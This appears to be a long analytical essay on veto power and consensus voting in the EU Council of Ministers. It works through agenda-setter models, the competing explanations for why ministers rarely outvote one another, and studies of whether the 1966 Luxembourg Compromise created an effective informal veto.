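König and Junge apply this theory to the Council. Membership grew from 12 to 27 and national interests grew further apart, so they would expect governments to reject more Commission proposals, yet adoption rates stayed high. The example suggests one possible explanation. If the Commission knows every government's limits, more veto players lead to smaller changes and fewer proposals, and the rejection rate can stay at zero. König and Junge consider this explanation, along with bargains in which governments trade support across proposals. Such bargains are possible because most laws deal with more than one issue. A government may accept 55 on one clause if it gets its way on another, so governments can agree on a wider range of outcomes than a single line would allow.

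### Why the default matters

A veto can protect the default but can't force a change. If the Commission is content with 20, a government that wants 35 can veto every proposal and the law will stay at 20. Even if the Commission proposes 50, the government is no better off than under the existing law, because 50 is as far above its ideal as 20 is below it. The veto benefits this government by preventing a law at 80.

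The same limit applies to laws that are already in force. Suppose the rule stands at 80 and has no end date. A government that wants 35 can veto a stricter rule, but it cannot use its veto to bring the rule down. If the rule instead lapses to 0 unless the Council renews it, the government prefers any rule below 70 to having none, so the Commission must come down to 70 to keep a rule in place. The end date lets the government use its veto to bargain for a looser rule.

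The worse the default is for a government with a veto, the weaker its veto is and the more the proposer can get. With a default of 30, a government that wants 35 will accept nothing above 40. With a default of 20 it will accept up to 50, and with a default of 0 it will accept up to 70.

This is Romer and Rosenthal's main result, and they suggested testing it on school budgets in Oregon. A school district there could spend up to a legal maximum without asking voters, but any larger budget needed their approval. The maximum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year, so districts that had spent little or nothing that year had a low fall-back, in many cases zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, these districts would end up spending more than districts with a high fall-back, because voters who rejected the budget would be risking their schools.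 The 1978 paper doesn't report a result because they were still preparing the test.

They also conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without permission than if voters must approve every tax, because a veto over more of the budget can be weaker. In the example, suppose the decisive voter wants 35. If officials may spend 20 without a vote, the voter will accept no more than 50. If they may spend nothing without a vote, the voter will accept up to 70 to avoid having no service at all.

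Governments can thus change the strength of a veto without changing anyone's votes, as they did for trade defence measures in 2004. The members of a joint AI lab would face the same choice when they decide whether a training run continues while they disagree.

### When the proposer has to guess

In the examples so far, the proposer knows exactly what the veto holder will accept, so no veto ever occurs. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer how powerful a veto is from how often its holder uses it. Presidents do veto bills, however, and the usual explanation is that the proposer is unsure what the president will accept.

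In the earlier example, the default is 20 and the Commission wants 80. The Commission now thinks that the government wants 35 with probability *p*, and otherwise wants 25. A government that wants 25 will accept at most 30. The Commission can offer 30, which the government will accept in either case, or 50, which it will accept only if it wants 35.

An offer of 30 is certain to leave the Commission 50 points from its ideal. An offer of 50 leaves it 30 points away if the government accepts, which has probability *p*, and 60 points away if the government vetoes and the law stays at 20. The expected distance is 30*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 30*p*, which is less than 50 when *p* is greater than one third. In that case the Commission offers 50, and the government vetoes with probability 1 − *p*.

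| Chance that the government wants 35 | Commission's best offer | Expected vetoes in 100 such proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 60 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 |

Vetoes are most frequent when the Commission is unsure of the government's limit but still thinks a proposal at 50 is worth the risk. There are none when the Commission is sure that the government is fairly flexible, which leads to a law at 50, or when it thinks the government is probably strict, which leads to a law at 30. A count of vetoes would make the government look strongest when the chance that it is flexible is 40%, because it then rejects 60 of every 100 proposals and the other 40 pass at 50. It does better when that chance is 30%, because the Commission then cautiously proposes 30 and the law passes every time.

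Disagreement also makes vetoes more likely. If the Commission wanted only 40, it would gain less from a bold offer and would risk a veto only when *p* was greater than one half. If it wanted 30, either kind of government would accept that, so it would have no reason to risk a veto.

The Commission can misjudge what a government will accept in two ways, only one of which is visible. If it offers 50 to a government that wants 25, the government vetoes the proposal and everyone learns of the mistake. If it offers 30 to a government that would have accepted 50, the law passes without dissent, and the Commission may never discover that it gave away 20 points unnecessarily. Bachrach and Baratz call this kind of mistake "misanticipated reactions". Part of a veto's effect may therefore come from vetoes that the holder would never have cast.

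A government that wants 35 has reason to encourage the mistake by sounding as though it wanted 25, because a law at 30 is 5 points from its ideal and a law at 50 is 15 points away. Cameron and McCarty, following earlier work by Steven Matthews, explain why such statements still carry some information. If every president described his limits honestly and Congress believed him, the moderate ones would copy the strict ones, so complete honesty can't last. A president who would happily sign the bill Congress likes best can gain by saying so, because he then gets that bill. All the others make the same threat, and Congress can't tell them apart. It therefore concedes more after a threat, although some threats are bluffs. Council diplomats gave Novak a similar reason for keeping their positions vague.

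Proposals that fail in the Council usually come back in a revised form. With full information, the chance of a revised proposal makes no difference to the offers, according to a result by David Primo that Cameron and McCarty report. With uncertainty, it gives a government a reason to veto a text that it prefers to the existing law. Suppose that after a veto there is an even chance that talks collapse and the law stays at 20, and that otherwise the Commission comes back with 30. A government that wants 35 would end up 10 points from its ideal on average if it refused the first offer. It would therefore refuse 48, which is 13 points away, even though it prefers 48 to the existing law. To avoid a veto, the Commission would have to make a first offer of 45 or lower.

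Cameron and McCarty call these strategic vetoes and expect more of them on important bills, which are more likely to return to the agenda after a veto. They also discuss models in which both sides use the veto to show voters where they stand. A single veto may therefore mean that one side misjudged what the other would accept, was trying to build a reputation, or was signaling to voters at home.

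Cameron and McCarty suggest looking instead at how often a law passes over the objections of someone who would have vetoed it. They mention a claim that early American presidents, out of deference to Congress, vetoed bills only to protect the Constitution. If so, Congress should have passed more laws that presidents disliked before the custom broke down than after. The same comparison could help with an informal veto in the Council, because the majority should override governments less often on matters they care about when a custom protects them, though the objections would again be hard to find.

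## Why ministers rarely outvote one another

For a few dozen laws from around 2000, researchers did find out what governments had objected to before they voted. A project called Decision-making in the European Union interviewed experts, mostly from inside the Council, about 66 contested Commission proposals. For every disputed point, the experts placed each of the 15 member states, the existing law and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimated how much each government cared. König and Junge dropped 18 proposals that had no usable figure for the existing law and matched the other 48 with the votes that ministers later cast.

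They predicted each vote by assuming, as in the example of the environmental rule, that a government votes for a text if it is closer to what the government wants than the existing law is. On that assumption, governments should have voted against 176 times out of 720, but they did so 14 times. The totals imply that 10 of those 14 votes were among the predicted ones. In the other 166 cases where a vote against was predicted, a government voted for a law although it seemed to prefer the existing one.

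König and Junge stress that their method gets more than three-quarters of the votes right, but a guess that every minister always votes yes would have been right 98% of the time. Some of the 166 cases are probably measurement errors, since the experts left gaps that König and Junge filled with statistical estimates.

The 540 yes votes that the method predicted need no special explanation. Where the experts gave a position, 64% of positions favoured more integration than the existing law, 28% favoured the existing law and 8% favoured less integration. *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2012) gives an example from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in which governments may disagree about which product standard the EU should adopt, yet all may prefer any common standard to separate national ones. They would then agree under any voting rule.

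Of the 166 puzzling votes, 47 were taken under unanimity. A minister with a veto has no defeat to hide and needs no partners, so an explanation of consensus that relies only on defeats or on partners cannot account for these votes. The sample is not a fair test of how often governments use vetoes, because the only one of the original 66 proposals that failed is not among the 48.

### A norm of consensus

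Many scholars think that ministers and diplomats consider it improper to outvote a colleague. Häge names Dorothee Heisenberg and Jeffrey Lewis as proponents of this account. In his summary, negotiators acquired a "consensus reflex" while the Luxembourg Compromise obliged them to keep talking until everyone agreed. Newcomers then learned the habit from colleagues they work with almost daily.

If this is right, dissent should be rare under any voting rule, and the majority should make concessions even to a government that could not have blocked the law. The habit should also weaken when many newcomers join at once.

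Kleine (2008) offers an explanation that does not depend on culture. She argues that informal norms that seem to be flawed departures from the formal rules are in fact the best arrangement, because they keep cooperation self-enforcing in ways the formal rules do not allow, so that each government keeps to the bargain out of its own interest.

A majority has a practical reason to accommodate reluctant governments. National governments and administrations have to apply most EU law, and an outvoted government may apply a law late or badly. Häge doubts that this explains much, since satisfying one more reluctant government matters less as membership grows. A strict law that a few states apply badly may be better than a weak law that all apply well.

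Much of the evidence for the norm is the high rate of agreement, which the rival accounts are also meant to explain. König and Junge add that if governments do not use the voting rules, it is odd that they fought over them in the negotiations for the Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon treaties. Defenders of the norm could reply that governments want insurance for the rare cases when it fails, but then the voting rules would still affect how they bargain.

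The enlargement of 2004 was a better test. Hosli and Nurmi had expected that avoiding votes would become impractical with more members and that the Council would need formal voting procedures. Häge's figures, which count abstentions as dissent, show an average consensus rate of 82% in the nine years with 15 members and 86% in 2004 to 2006, when the EU had 25. Ten countries had joined at once without visibly weakening the habit of consensus. The rate dropped around 2010, but the norm account does not explain a six-year delay.

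Ławniczak, in *The Practice of Consensus in the Council of the European Union*, calls consensus "inefficient, unintended and surprisingly stable". That description fits a habit better than a calculation, but it doesn't show what the habit is. In her interviews, Novak found a strong norm about how the losing side should behave. Once a majority exists, other delegations, the presidency and the Commission all encourage opponents to join it. A minister who has not announced a vote against by the time of the political agreement is not supposed to change his mind later, although he has the legal right to.

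These two norms have opposite effects on minorities, who get a better law if the majority is expected to accommodate everyone and nothing if losers are expected to fall in line. Novak's interviewees described concessions to states that could not block as exceptions, reserved for large states and claims of vital interest.

### Trading support across files

König and Junge themselves attribute the consensus to logrolling. Suppose one government would lose 2 from a fisheries law and gain 5 from a car law, while another would gain 5 from the fisheries law and lose 2 from the car law. Each would vote against one law if it considered that law alone. If they support both, each gains 3, and neither vote records any opposition.

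According to König and Junge, the way the Council works makes such trades easier. The ambassadors handle the unresolved points of many files from different fields at once, so they can trade across fields. Ministers get the 5% to 10% of points still open, and because each minister covers one field, they can trade within it.

To see whether trades could produce consensus, König and Junge combined each proposal with up to nine others from the same field or the same year. For each package size, they drew 1,000 random combinations and calculated how many governments would prefer the whole package to the existing laws. Support rose steeply once they linked only a few proposals. When they repeated this with invented governments that had random positions, support did not rise.

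The contrast shows that real governments gain on average from the Council's output, but it doesn't show that they trade. If a government likes most laws and dislikes a few, a larger package is more likely to leave it better off, whether or not anyone has struck a deal. With random positions, the average gain is zero and a larger package makes no difference. König and Junge say they measured only the potential for trades.

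They also checked whether the fields with the most potential had the fewest votes against.

| Policy field | Predicted rank for consensus | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| General affairs | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Economic and financial affairs | 2 | 0 of 75 |
| Fisheries | 3 | 3 of 90 |
| Internal market | 4 | 6 of 165 |
| Agriculture | 5 | 2 of 165 |
| Justice and home affairs | 6 | 0 of 29 |

The prediction is right about the top two fields but fails below them, since agriculture and justice had proportionally fewer votes against than fisheries and the internal market. König and Junge attribute the result for justice to the sample, which contained only two proposals from that field. The whole comparison depends on 11 votes, too few to confirm or refute their account.

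Logrolling offers an explanation for the 47 silent votes under unanimity, since a government with a veto could have traded its consent for something it wanted more. It explains less under majority voting, because a majority that already has enough votes does not need to trade for another. The extra votes must then come from deals that governments made before anyone was sure of the count, or from a habit of including everyone.

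Häge objects that trading gets harder as the number of governments grows, so the trading account should predict less consensus after 2004. In 2012 Golub tested whether large states buy small states' votes with money from the EU budget and found virtually no evidence that they do. A model in which governments sell votes predicted outcomes no better than one in which they trade them. This is evidence against payments from the budget, but governments may still trade support on one policy for support on another.

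### Blocking minorities that end in compromise

In Häge's account, a diplomat facing 24 other governments and several disputed points can't work out the best available deal, but he can see whose position is close to his own. Häge assumes that if the diplomat's group is too small to block a decision, he therefore joins the group with the nearest position, provided it is at least as large as his own. Once he belongs to a blocking minority, the others can't ignore him, and he has given up little because the position of the group he joined was close to his own.

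Häge turned the rule into a computer simulation. Governments start at random points on a 21 by 21 grid, which represents two disputed issues, and take turns to stay or move. A run ends when one group becomes large enough to adopt the law alone, which counts as a contested decision, or when every government belongs to a group that can block. In the second case, nothing can pass unless all the groups agree, which counts as consensus.

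With 25 governments and a threshold of 72%, a law needs 18 votes, so eight governments can block it. In a typical run, the governments have formed groups of twelve, nine, three and one after two rounds. The group of three then joins the nine, and the single government joins the twelve. That leaves groups of thirteen and twelve, either of which can block the other.

In 1,000 runs for each membership size, the simulation produced consensus in 89% of cases with 12 members and 85% with 15 or 25. The real averages were 75%, 82% and 86%, although the figure for 12 members comes from 1994 alone. Häge reports that the simulation removes 95% of the error, but he measures this against a coin toss, which any model that predicts frequent consensus would beat. He also designed the model to give a high rate of consensus. It is more informative that the simulated rate barely changes between 15 and 25 members,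 because he did not design the model to produce that result.

His real example is a law on batteries that ministers agreed in December 2004. France opposed any ban on cadmium because it feared for jobs at a large domestic battery factory. Sweden and Denmark wanted an immediate, complete ban, and Germany and others wanted an exemption for cordless power tools. Governments also disagreed about what share of used batteries states should have to collect, with demands ranging from 40% to more than 60%. Between late November and 20 December they formed three groups with 117, 104 and 91 votes, each large enough to block the law, which took 90 votes.

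All three groups therefore had to agree, and they compromised. The exemption for power tools stayed, with a review after four years "with a view to" a ban, and the collection target became 45% after ten years. This outcome fits the model, but the vote does not, because Belgium, Ireland, Italy and Greece abstained even though all four belonged to blocking groups. A blocking group wins concessions as a group, but individual members may still dislike the result. Slovenia, which had four votes, belonged to none of the three groups and could not block, yet it did not abstain.

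A larger difficulty is that the simulation continues after a majority becomes available. In the typical run, the groups of twelve and nine could have agreed on a text after the second round and outvoted the other four governments. Häge assumes that they wait, and argues that the smaller group has a reason to, because it grows from nine to twelve and can then ask for more. This conflicts with Novak's interviews, in which the presidency is in a hurry. If her interviewees are right about most files, many governments never join a blocking group, and the model overstates how much of the consensus comes from compromise.

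In the model, a lower voting threshold also makes blocking harder and consensus less common. With 27 members of equal weight, eight can block a decision under a 74% threshold, but ten are needed under a 65% threshold. Häge used these thresholds to represent the old voting rule and the one that replaced it in November 2014, and predicted that consensus would fall from 88% to 63%, which researchers can now check.

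László, who also counts abstentions, found 65% consensus from 2015 to 2023, which is very close to the forecast, but the drop began before the rule change of November 2014. If it had followed the change, and ministers had adopted acts at an even pace, about 25% of the acts from 2010 to 2019 would have been contested. The actual share was 36%, so dissent must already have been high before the change.

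In early 2014, Novak had made a different forecast. She expected the presidency to keep seeking a majority and governments to keep building blocking minorities, and did not think the new rule alone would cause a pronounced rise in open opposition. She thought that if opposition did rise, the cause would be the economic crisis, which had made governments less reluctant to dissent openly. The timing of the rise fits her forecast better than Häge's, though the crisis is only one of several things that changed around 2010.

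### Silence to avoid blame

In *The Silence of Ministers*, Novak (2013) argues that losing governments vote yes because ministers expect their constituents to blame them for failing to defend the national interest if they vote against a law. Her interviewees added that voters and journalists see a vote against as a failed negotiation and seldom as principled opposition. Voting against a law also makes it harder for a government to pass the national legislation that applies it, because opponents can quote the government's own objections. Some governments told their diplomats explicitly not to publicise defeats.

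On this account, publicity should make ministers quieter. A member of the Council's secretariat told Novak that broadcasting sessions on the internet deters ministers on the losing side from voting against a law. Public access to some sessions also moved decisions to the lunch break. Kleine's incomplete draft, *Negotiating with your mouth full*, examines this kind of shift using a dataset of meal breaks, when nobody took minutes, at Council meetings from 1990 to 2018.

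Publicity can also remove opposition before the vote. Negotiators in the Environment Council told Novak that the presidency sometimes moved a discussion into public session on purpose, because ministers could not be seen to reject environmental protection. They said that some laws passed this way that ministers would have rejected behind closed doors. The ministers' silence changed the outcome in these cases, and it came from pressure from the audience at home rather than from anyone's power to block. But environment is also among the fields where governments dissent most often. Novak attributes this to the credit a minister can gain by opposing an environmental law as too weak, even if he knows it will pass.

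Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation. Novak notes that losers also joined the majority before 1993, when voters could not yet see how ministers voted. Those ministers must have had another reason, perhaps the embarrassment of losing in front of colleagues, which her interviewees also mentioned. Fear of blame also doesn't explain the 47 yes votes under unanimity, because a minister who could have vetoed a law has not been defeated when it passes.

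In Novak's account, blocking power still matters earlier in the negotiations, when delegations build blocking minorities to win concessions and the presidency and the Commission try to break them up. Ministers' silence comes only afterwards, so it can't be used to judge how much the threat of blocking changed the text.

### Threats that ministers carry out

Ministers sometimes vote against a law that will pass anyway, despite the incentives to stay silent. Finke (2017), in *Underneath the culture of consensus*, suggests that many of these votes result from failed threats. During the negotiations, a minister threatens to vote against a text unless the others meet a demand. If they refuse and he then votes in favour, nobody will believe his next threat, so he votes against.

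If a minister threatens to vote against ten proposals in a year and the others give in on six, the register will show four votes against. If they give in on nine, it will show one. Among ministers who threaten equally often, the one with the fewest recorded votes against is the most successful. But a minister who never asks for anything will have none, so the register alone isn't enough to tell a strong negotiator from a passive one.

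Under majority voting, one minister can't veto a law, so a threat to vote against it has force only if the presidency might need that vote for its majority or other governments want to avoid open opposition. Finke's account therefore relies partly on the coalition account or the consensus norm.

The more common view is that ministers vote against laws for an audience at home. A minister who can't stop a law loses nothing on the substance by opposing it, and can show voters, lobbies or parliament that he held out. On this view, a minister may vote against a law without having demanded anything in the negotiations, and a concession on the text would not necessarily change his vote. Votes against should be most frequent where a parliament or the press is watching.

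To compare the two views, Finke looked at whether a national parliament had scrutinised the file, which he treats as a measure of how visible the negotiations were. Conditions that made a minister's threats believable strongly affected whether the minister voted against the file when there was no scrutiny, but had no effect when there was. This is hard to explain if all dissent is for show, because the effect appears where voters and parliaments could see least.

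His evidence is indirect because he did not observe threats. He identified domestic conditions under which a minister could make a credible threat and checked whether votes against laws followed. Those conditions might also make a minister more hostile to a law for other reasons. He found no effect under parliamentary scrutiny, but that result has more than one possible explanation. A minister whose parliament is watching may vote against a law because the parliament expects it, which would hide any effect of threats.

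Both explanations may therefore hold, for different governments. Novak thinks signalling to voters is rare and largely confined to a few countries, in particular Denmark, Germany and Britain. If so, these three would account for many of the dissenting votes aimed at voters at home in counts that go back before Brexit, and a count of dissent that includes them would be a poor guide to failed threats.

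### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly in what a reluctant government should have received in return for its yes.

| Explanation | Why a reluctant government votes yes | What it should have received | Does the power to block do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of accommodation | The majority changed the text out of habit or to keep the EU together | A concession, even if it could not block | No |
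| Logrolling | It cared more about another file | A gain in another file | Partly, because a vote that others need is worth more |
| Coalition building | Its group could block, and the groups compromised | A concession in the same text, for its group | Yes |
| Blame avoidance | It lost and hid the defeat | Nothing | Not at the vote, though it may have done so earlier |
| Threats | The others met its demand | What it demanded, or else it votes against | Yes, if the presidency might need its vote |
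| Signals to voters | It has no audience that would reward a vote against | Nothing in particular | No |

The most useful cases are governments that opposed a text and belonged to no group large enough to block it. If they regularly won changes to the text, the majority was following a norm. If they won nothing there but did unusually well on other files in the same months, they were probably trading. If they won nothing anywhere and still voted yes, Novak's account fits best. Slovenia's vote on batteries is one such case, but classifying it requires knowing what Slovenia wanted from other files that winter.

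Häge proposes a second test, based on how positions change during the talks. When two groups trade, both should move at about the same time to a position that neither held before, and the moves may be large. When groups merge to block, the smaller one should move a short distance to the larger one's existing position. Council documents record enough positions to trace this for some files, as he did for batteries.

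Proposals that require unanimity offer a third comparison. A government cannot be outvoted on them and needs no partners to block them, so its consent to a change when it preferred the existing law suggests a trade, a norm or outside pressure. A researcher would have to include proposals that failed or that the Commission withdrew, which the voting register omits.

Since 2020, researchers have mostly studied whether consensus survived the EU's crises, and less often what explains it. In *Enduring consensus*, Novak, Rozenberg and Bendjaballah (2020) used data on lawmaking from 1996 to 2019 and found that conflict had grown only moderately. They attribute this to both a norm and strategies of cooperation. They also cite newer causes that have little to do with blocking, such as fewer proposals and an alliance of pro-EU parties in the Parliament. László studies a similar question in a thesis,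 using only recorded votes. Pourebrahimi and colleagues account for public attitudes to the EU and which state held the presidency, both of which bear on signals and blame, but the outcome they study is also the recorded vote.

Wratil and Hobolt, in *Contestation and Responsiveness in EU Council Deliberations*, come closer because they study what governments do before the vote. They find that consensus at the voting stage masks fundamental conflict during the negotiations. This is strong evidence against the idea that ministers vote together because they agreed all along, but it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations, all of which also imply conflict before the vote. It would help to know how often a blocking minority exists, but Häge notes in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* that little is known about this.

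## The Luxembourg Compromise as a test of the informal veto

In January 1966 the governments of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, issued a statement that many politicians and scholars came to read as giving every member a veto, even where the treaty let a majority decide. The treaty still required unanimity for some laws and only a qualified majority for others. If the informal veto was as strong as its reputation, both kinds of law should have been about equally hard to pass, but if it was mostly a myth, proposals under majority voting should have passed more easily. Researchers have compared the two and disagree about what the comparison proves.

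### What the six governments agreed

The EEC had six members: France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its founding treaty provided for qualified majority voting in many more fields from 1 January 1966. At the end of June 1965, after a dispute over how to finance the common farm policy, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, ordered his ministers and diplomats to boycott the EEC, according to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*. De Gaulle was probably more concerned about the coming change in voting than about farm financing.

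When the six met again in Luxembourg in January 1966, the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, wanted a political agreement rather than a treaty amendment. Under it, the Council would not take a majority vote if any member objected that the question was vital to its country. The other five did not accept this. The Italian and Belgian ministers proposed that the Council should keep trying for unanimity in such cases but could still vote in the end.

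The EEC Council's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966) sets out the result in four points. When a majority could decide but "very important interests" of one or more members are at stake, ministers will try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that all can adopt. The French delegation considers that in such cases they must keep talking until everyone agrees. The six delegations note that they disagree about what to do if they cannot all agree. They do not think this disagreement should stop the EEC's work from resuming.

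All six therefore promised to look for agreement, but only France claimed a veto, which the other five did not accept. The text left open who decides whether an interest is important enough, and CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise* adds that it provided no way to arbitrate a dispute. The six did agree to settle a list of farm issues by common consent rather than majority vote, including the financing of the farm policy and the common prices for milk, beef, sugar and other products.

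Officials did not treat the Luxembourg Compromise as law. Pierre Werner, the Luxembourg prime minister who chaired the meeting, called the statements "declarations of intent of a political nature". In Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, the government describes the compromise as a practical understanding that changed no article of the treaties. In Hansard (1982), the minister Malcolm Rifkind says it "is not a legal document". According to Eurofound's *Luxembourg compromise*, the Commission and the Court of Justice never recognised it.

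The same communiqué contains a second agreement, that the Commission should contact the governments through their ambassadors before adopting any particularly important proposal. A government could then raise an objection with the Commission before there was a proposal to vote on.

### Ten claims and hundreds of blocked proposals

Most scholars think that the Council followed the French reading in practice. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, quote two leading examples. Anthony Teasdale wrote in 1993 that governments formally invoked the compromise perhaps ten times in the 15 years after 1966. In his account, they rarely needed to because the Council did not adopt proposals that one state opposed, even on routine grounds, and hundreds of proposals failed as a result. Andrew Moravcsik wrote in 1998 that the Council in effect decided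 by unanimity even where the treaty authorised a majority vote. CVCE instead describes governments invoking the compromise frequently, sometimes over minor issues, but it agrees that unanimity became the normal procedure.

Teasdale's version is a case of anticipated reactions, so it needs evidence about the hundreds of proposals. Golub and Ovádek find little in the literature beyond officials' conflicting memories. Dewost, the legal adviser in the Council's secretariat, recalled only a few isolated majority votes a year before 1980. Jean De Ruyt, a former Belgian ambassador, put the total at six to ten for 1966 to 1974 and about 35 for 1974 to 1979, although he joined the ambassadors' committee only in 1982. In its reports, however, the Commission called majority voting standard practice by 1977.

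In 1982 Britain claimed a vital interest under the compromise to stop ministers from voting on that year's farm prices, but they voted anyway. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted a cut in Britain's payments to the EEC budget and had threatened to obstruct the Council until she got it. According to Reestman and Beukers (2017), in *Not dead yet*, France and Ireland, which were among the states that usually backed such claims, refused this time because Britain's interest had nothing to do with the substance of the decision.

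France's refusal to support Britain's claim of vital interest decided the 1982 vote. The Council had 63 weighted votes, and a qualified majority needed about 45. Britain and France had ten each, so if France had also withheld its votes, the other eight members would have had only 43. Such a claim stopped a vote if enough other governments withheld their votes in support, and in this case too few did.

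The practice continued after the override. In 1985 Germany, which had opposed the informal veto on principle, invoked the French paragraph and asked for talks to continue until everyone agreed.

### How long directives waited

Golub tested the standard view in 1999 by measuring delay. He collected the 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed from 1974 to 1995. He concentrated on directives, which oblige states to reach a result but let them choose the means, because other kinds of act were often routine. By the end of 1996 the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, 135 were pending, and the Commission had withdrawn 121.

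The years that scholars had called the EEC's dark ages look quite productive in his data. The median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. The Council adopted about forty directives a year, and the backlog stayed stable. The slump came later, from 1979 to 1983.

That improvement shows that the Council was not paralysed, but it does not show that majority voting was the reason, because the medians combine proposals under both rules. To separate the two rules, Golub used event history analysis, a family of methods for studying how long something takes to happen. An ordinary regression has to drop pending proposals or treat their wait as finished, whereas event history analysis counts a proposal still pending after 900 days as one that took at least 900.

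His model estimates the factor by which each circumstance lengthens or shortens the wait. These include the voting rule, the European Parliament's role, the accession of new members, the size of the backlog and Thatcher's arrival in office. The coefficient for qualified majority voting is −1.36. Since *e* to the power −1.36 is about 0.26, a directive under majority voting took about 26% as long as a comparable directive under unanimity. The table below applies his coefficients to an imaginary directive that would have taken 1,000 days under unanimity before 1979.

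| When the Commission made the proposal | Wait under unanimity | Wait under qualified majority | Time saved by majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | 1,000 days | About 260 days | 74% |
| From 1979 | About 1,380 days | About 1,200 days | 13% |

Golub concludes from the first row that majority voting worked throughout the 1970s and that scholars have greatly overstated the compromise. He would expect no such gap if every government had held a veto. He also finds that majority voting was no faster after the Single European Act took effect in 1987 than before, although the Act was supposed to restore the treaty's voting rules.

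The second row is harder to reconcile with Golub's conclusion. Thatcher led one of nine governments, and one government cannot block a qualified majority. If the formal rules worked, her hostility should have slowed proposals that needed her consent far more than those that did not. Instead, waits grew by 38% under unanimity and by 362% under majority voting, as if the other governments had become unwilling to outvote her. Golub's variable marks every proposal made from 1979 onwards, so the estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed at that time. Even so, they seem to fit an informal veto better than the absence of one. Golub suspects that a "veto culture" emerged after 1993, when waits under majority voting lengthened by a further 91%, although that estimate is statistically weak.

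Golub concedes to his critics that majority voting might have been even faster without the compromise, and that the compromise may have stalled a few crucial proposals. He thinks only case studies can settle the second point. He notes that Moravcsik's detailed histories contain only a handful of cases in which a government successfully demanded unanimity where the treaty allowed a majority. All concern the farm policy of the late 1960s, the field in which the six member states had promised in 1966 to decide by common consent.

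### The Paris declaration of 1974

If the informal veto slowed the Council, removing it should have made the Council faster. Heads of government appeared to remove it at their December 1974 meeting in Paris, where they declared it necessary to renounce the practice of "making agreement on all questions conditional on the unanimous consent" of the member states. Golub and Ovádek treat this as a rare case of governments using one informal agreement to renounce another.

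The governments had agreed in advance that some of them were abusing unanimity, but disagreed about how to say so. Britain insisted that the text mention either the compromise or vital interests, and Germany would accept neither. The final declaration renounces the practice of requiring unanimity on "all questions", whatever each state thinks of the conclusions reached in Luxembourg. A government could sign it and still claim a veto on questions it considered vital. The British prime minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that nobody had agreed to change the practice regarding the compromise. He had reason to play the declaration down, because his party was divided over Europe and a referendum on membership was six months away.

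Golub and Ovádek nevertheless expected an effect, since governments wanted faster decisions and the Commission supported the change. They predicted that after the summit, the Commission would base more of its proposals on treaty articles that allow majority voting, the Council would less often switch such proposals to an article that requires unanimity, and proposals under majority voting would pass faster than before.

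The article tests its second prediction on 28 proposals on farm tariffs, which it follows through the archives. These are a good test because the Commission and the Council had argued for years over whether to base such proposals on Article 43 of the treaty, which allowed majority voting, or Article 28, which nearly always meant unanimity. According to the article's list of cases, the Commission chose Article 43 for 11 of 13 proposals before the summit and for 10 of 15 afterwards. (The text gives 10 of 13 for the earlier period, which does not match the list.) The Council switched ten of the first eleven to unanimity and nine of the later ten. The average time to adoption rose from 93 to 100 days.

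Golub and Ovádek tested the other two predictions on 1,616 proposals of all kinds, 785 from the two years before the summit and 831 from the two years after, which they tracked until 1981. Both the number and the share of proposals under majority voting fell after the summit. To measure speed, they used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass at any given moment compared with a similar one. Before the summit, majority voting raised that likelihood by nearly 30% after three weeks of negotiation, 70% after three months and 125% after a year. The pattern was virtually the same after the summit.

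The advantage of majority voting was largest for directives. Compared with directives under unanimity before the summit, directives under majority voting passed at a rate 400% higher before the summit and 230% higher after it. This fall goes against the prediction, though it is not statistically significant at the usual level. For regulations, which apply directly in every state, the corresponding figures are 43% and 25%.

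None of the three predictions held, so the declaration had no measurable effect. Teasdale had also said in 1993 that it changed nothing, but he thought this was because the informal veto was too entrenched for a declaration to remove. Golub and Ovádek think there was almost no veto to remove. They point out that about 70% of all proposals in the period, and about 20% of directives, came under majority voting, whereas Moravcsik had suggested that nearly all decisions formally required unanimity. They also cite an analysis the Commission prepared for the summit, which found only five proposals that governments were improperly blocking with veto threats.

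Both accounts predict no change in 1974, so comparing the periods before and after cannot show which is right. The case against the standard view depends on the other finding, that majority voting was faster in both periods.

### Laws that passed quickly because they had changed

Golub and Ovádek compare majority votes to the use of nuclear weapons. A fully effective deterrent is never used, so counting detonations cannot show what a nuclear arsenal achieves. They argue that a handful of majority votes a year likewise does not show that majority voting was irrelevant, because the possibility of a vote may have pushed reluctant governments to settle. The comparison is sound, but it applies equally to the veto, so ten claims in 15 years do not show that the informal veto was irrelevant. Golub and Ovádek address this problem for votes by measuring the speed of decision-making. Whether speed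 also measures the effect of the veto depends on what the veto did to proposals.

Governments had kept unanimity for subjects they considered sensitive, so proposals under majority voting may have passed faster because they were easier. Golub and Ovádek found that their results held after accounting for how far apart the governments stood on Europe and on left and right, but those measures describe the Council as a whole, not how sensitive a particular tariff or standard was. In Golub's data, the gap between the two voting rules narrowed sharply after 1979, even though the division of subjects between them did not change until 1987. This suggests that subject matter is not the whole explanation. In separate work, Ovádek avoided the problem by comparing the Council with itself over time. He found that the EEC adopted significantly fewer laws during the boycott, with no obvious lasting effect.

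Another difficulty is that a softened proposal can pass quickly. In one of the tariff cases, for example, the Commission used Article 43 in April 1975 to propose suspending or reducing import duties on a long list of farm and fishery products. Ireland opposed several of the cuts on fish, and Italy objected to those on white beans and bitter oranges. In May a senior Commission official, Klaus Meyer, wrote that the Paris declaration had strengthened the case for majority voting and that the prospect of a vote had helped move the isolated Irish delegation towards a compromise.

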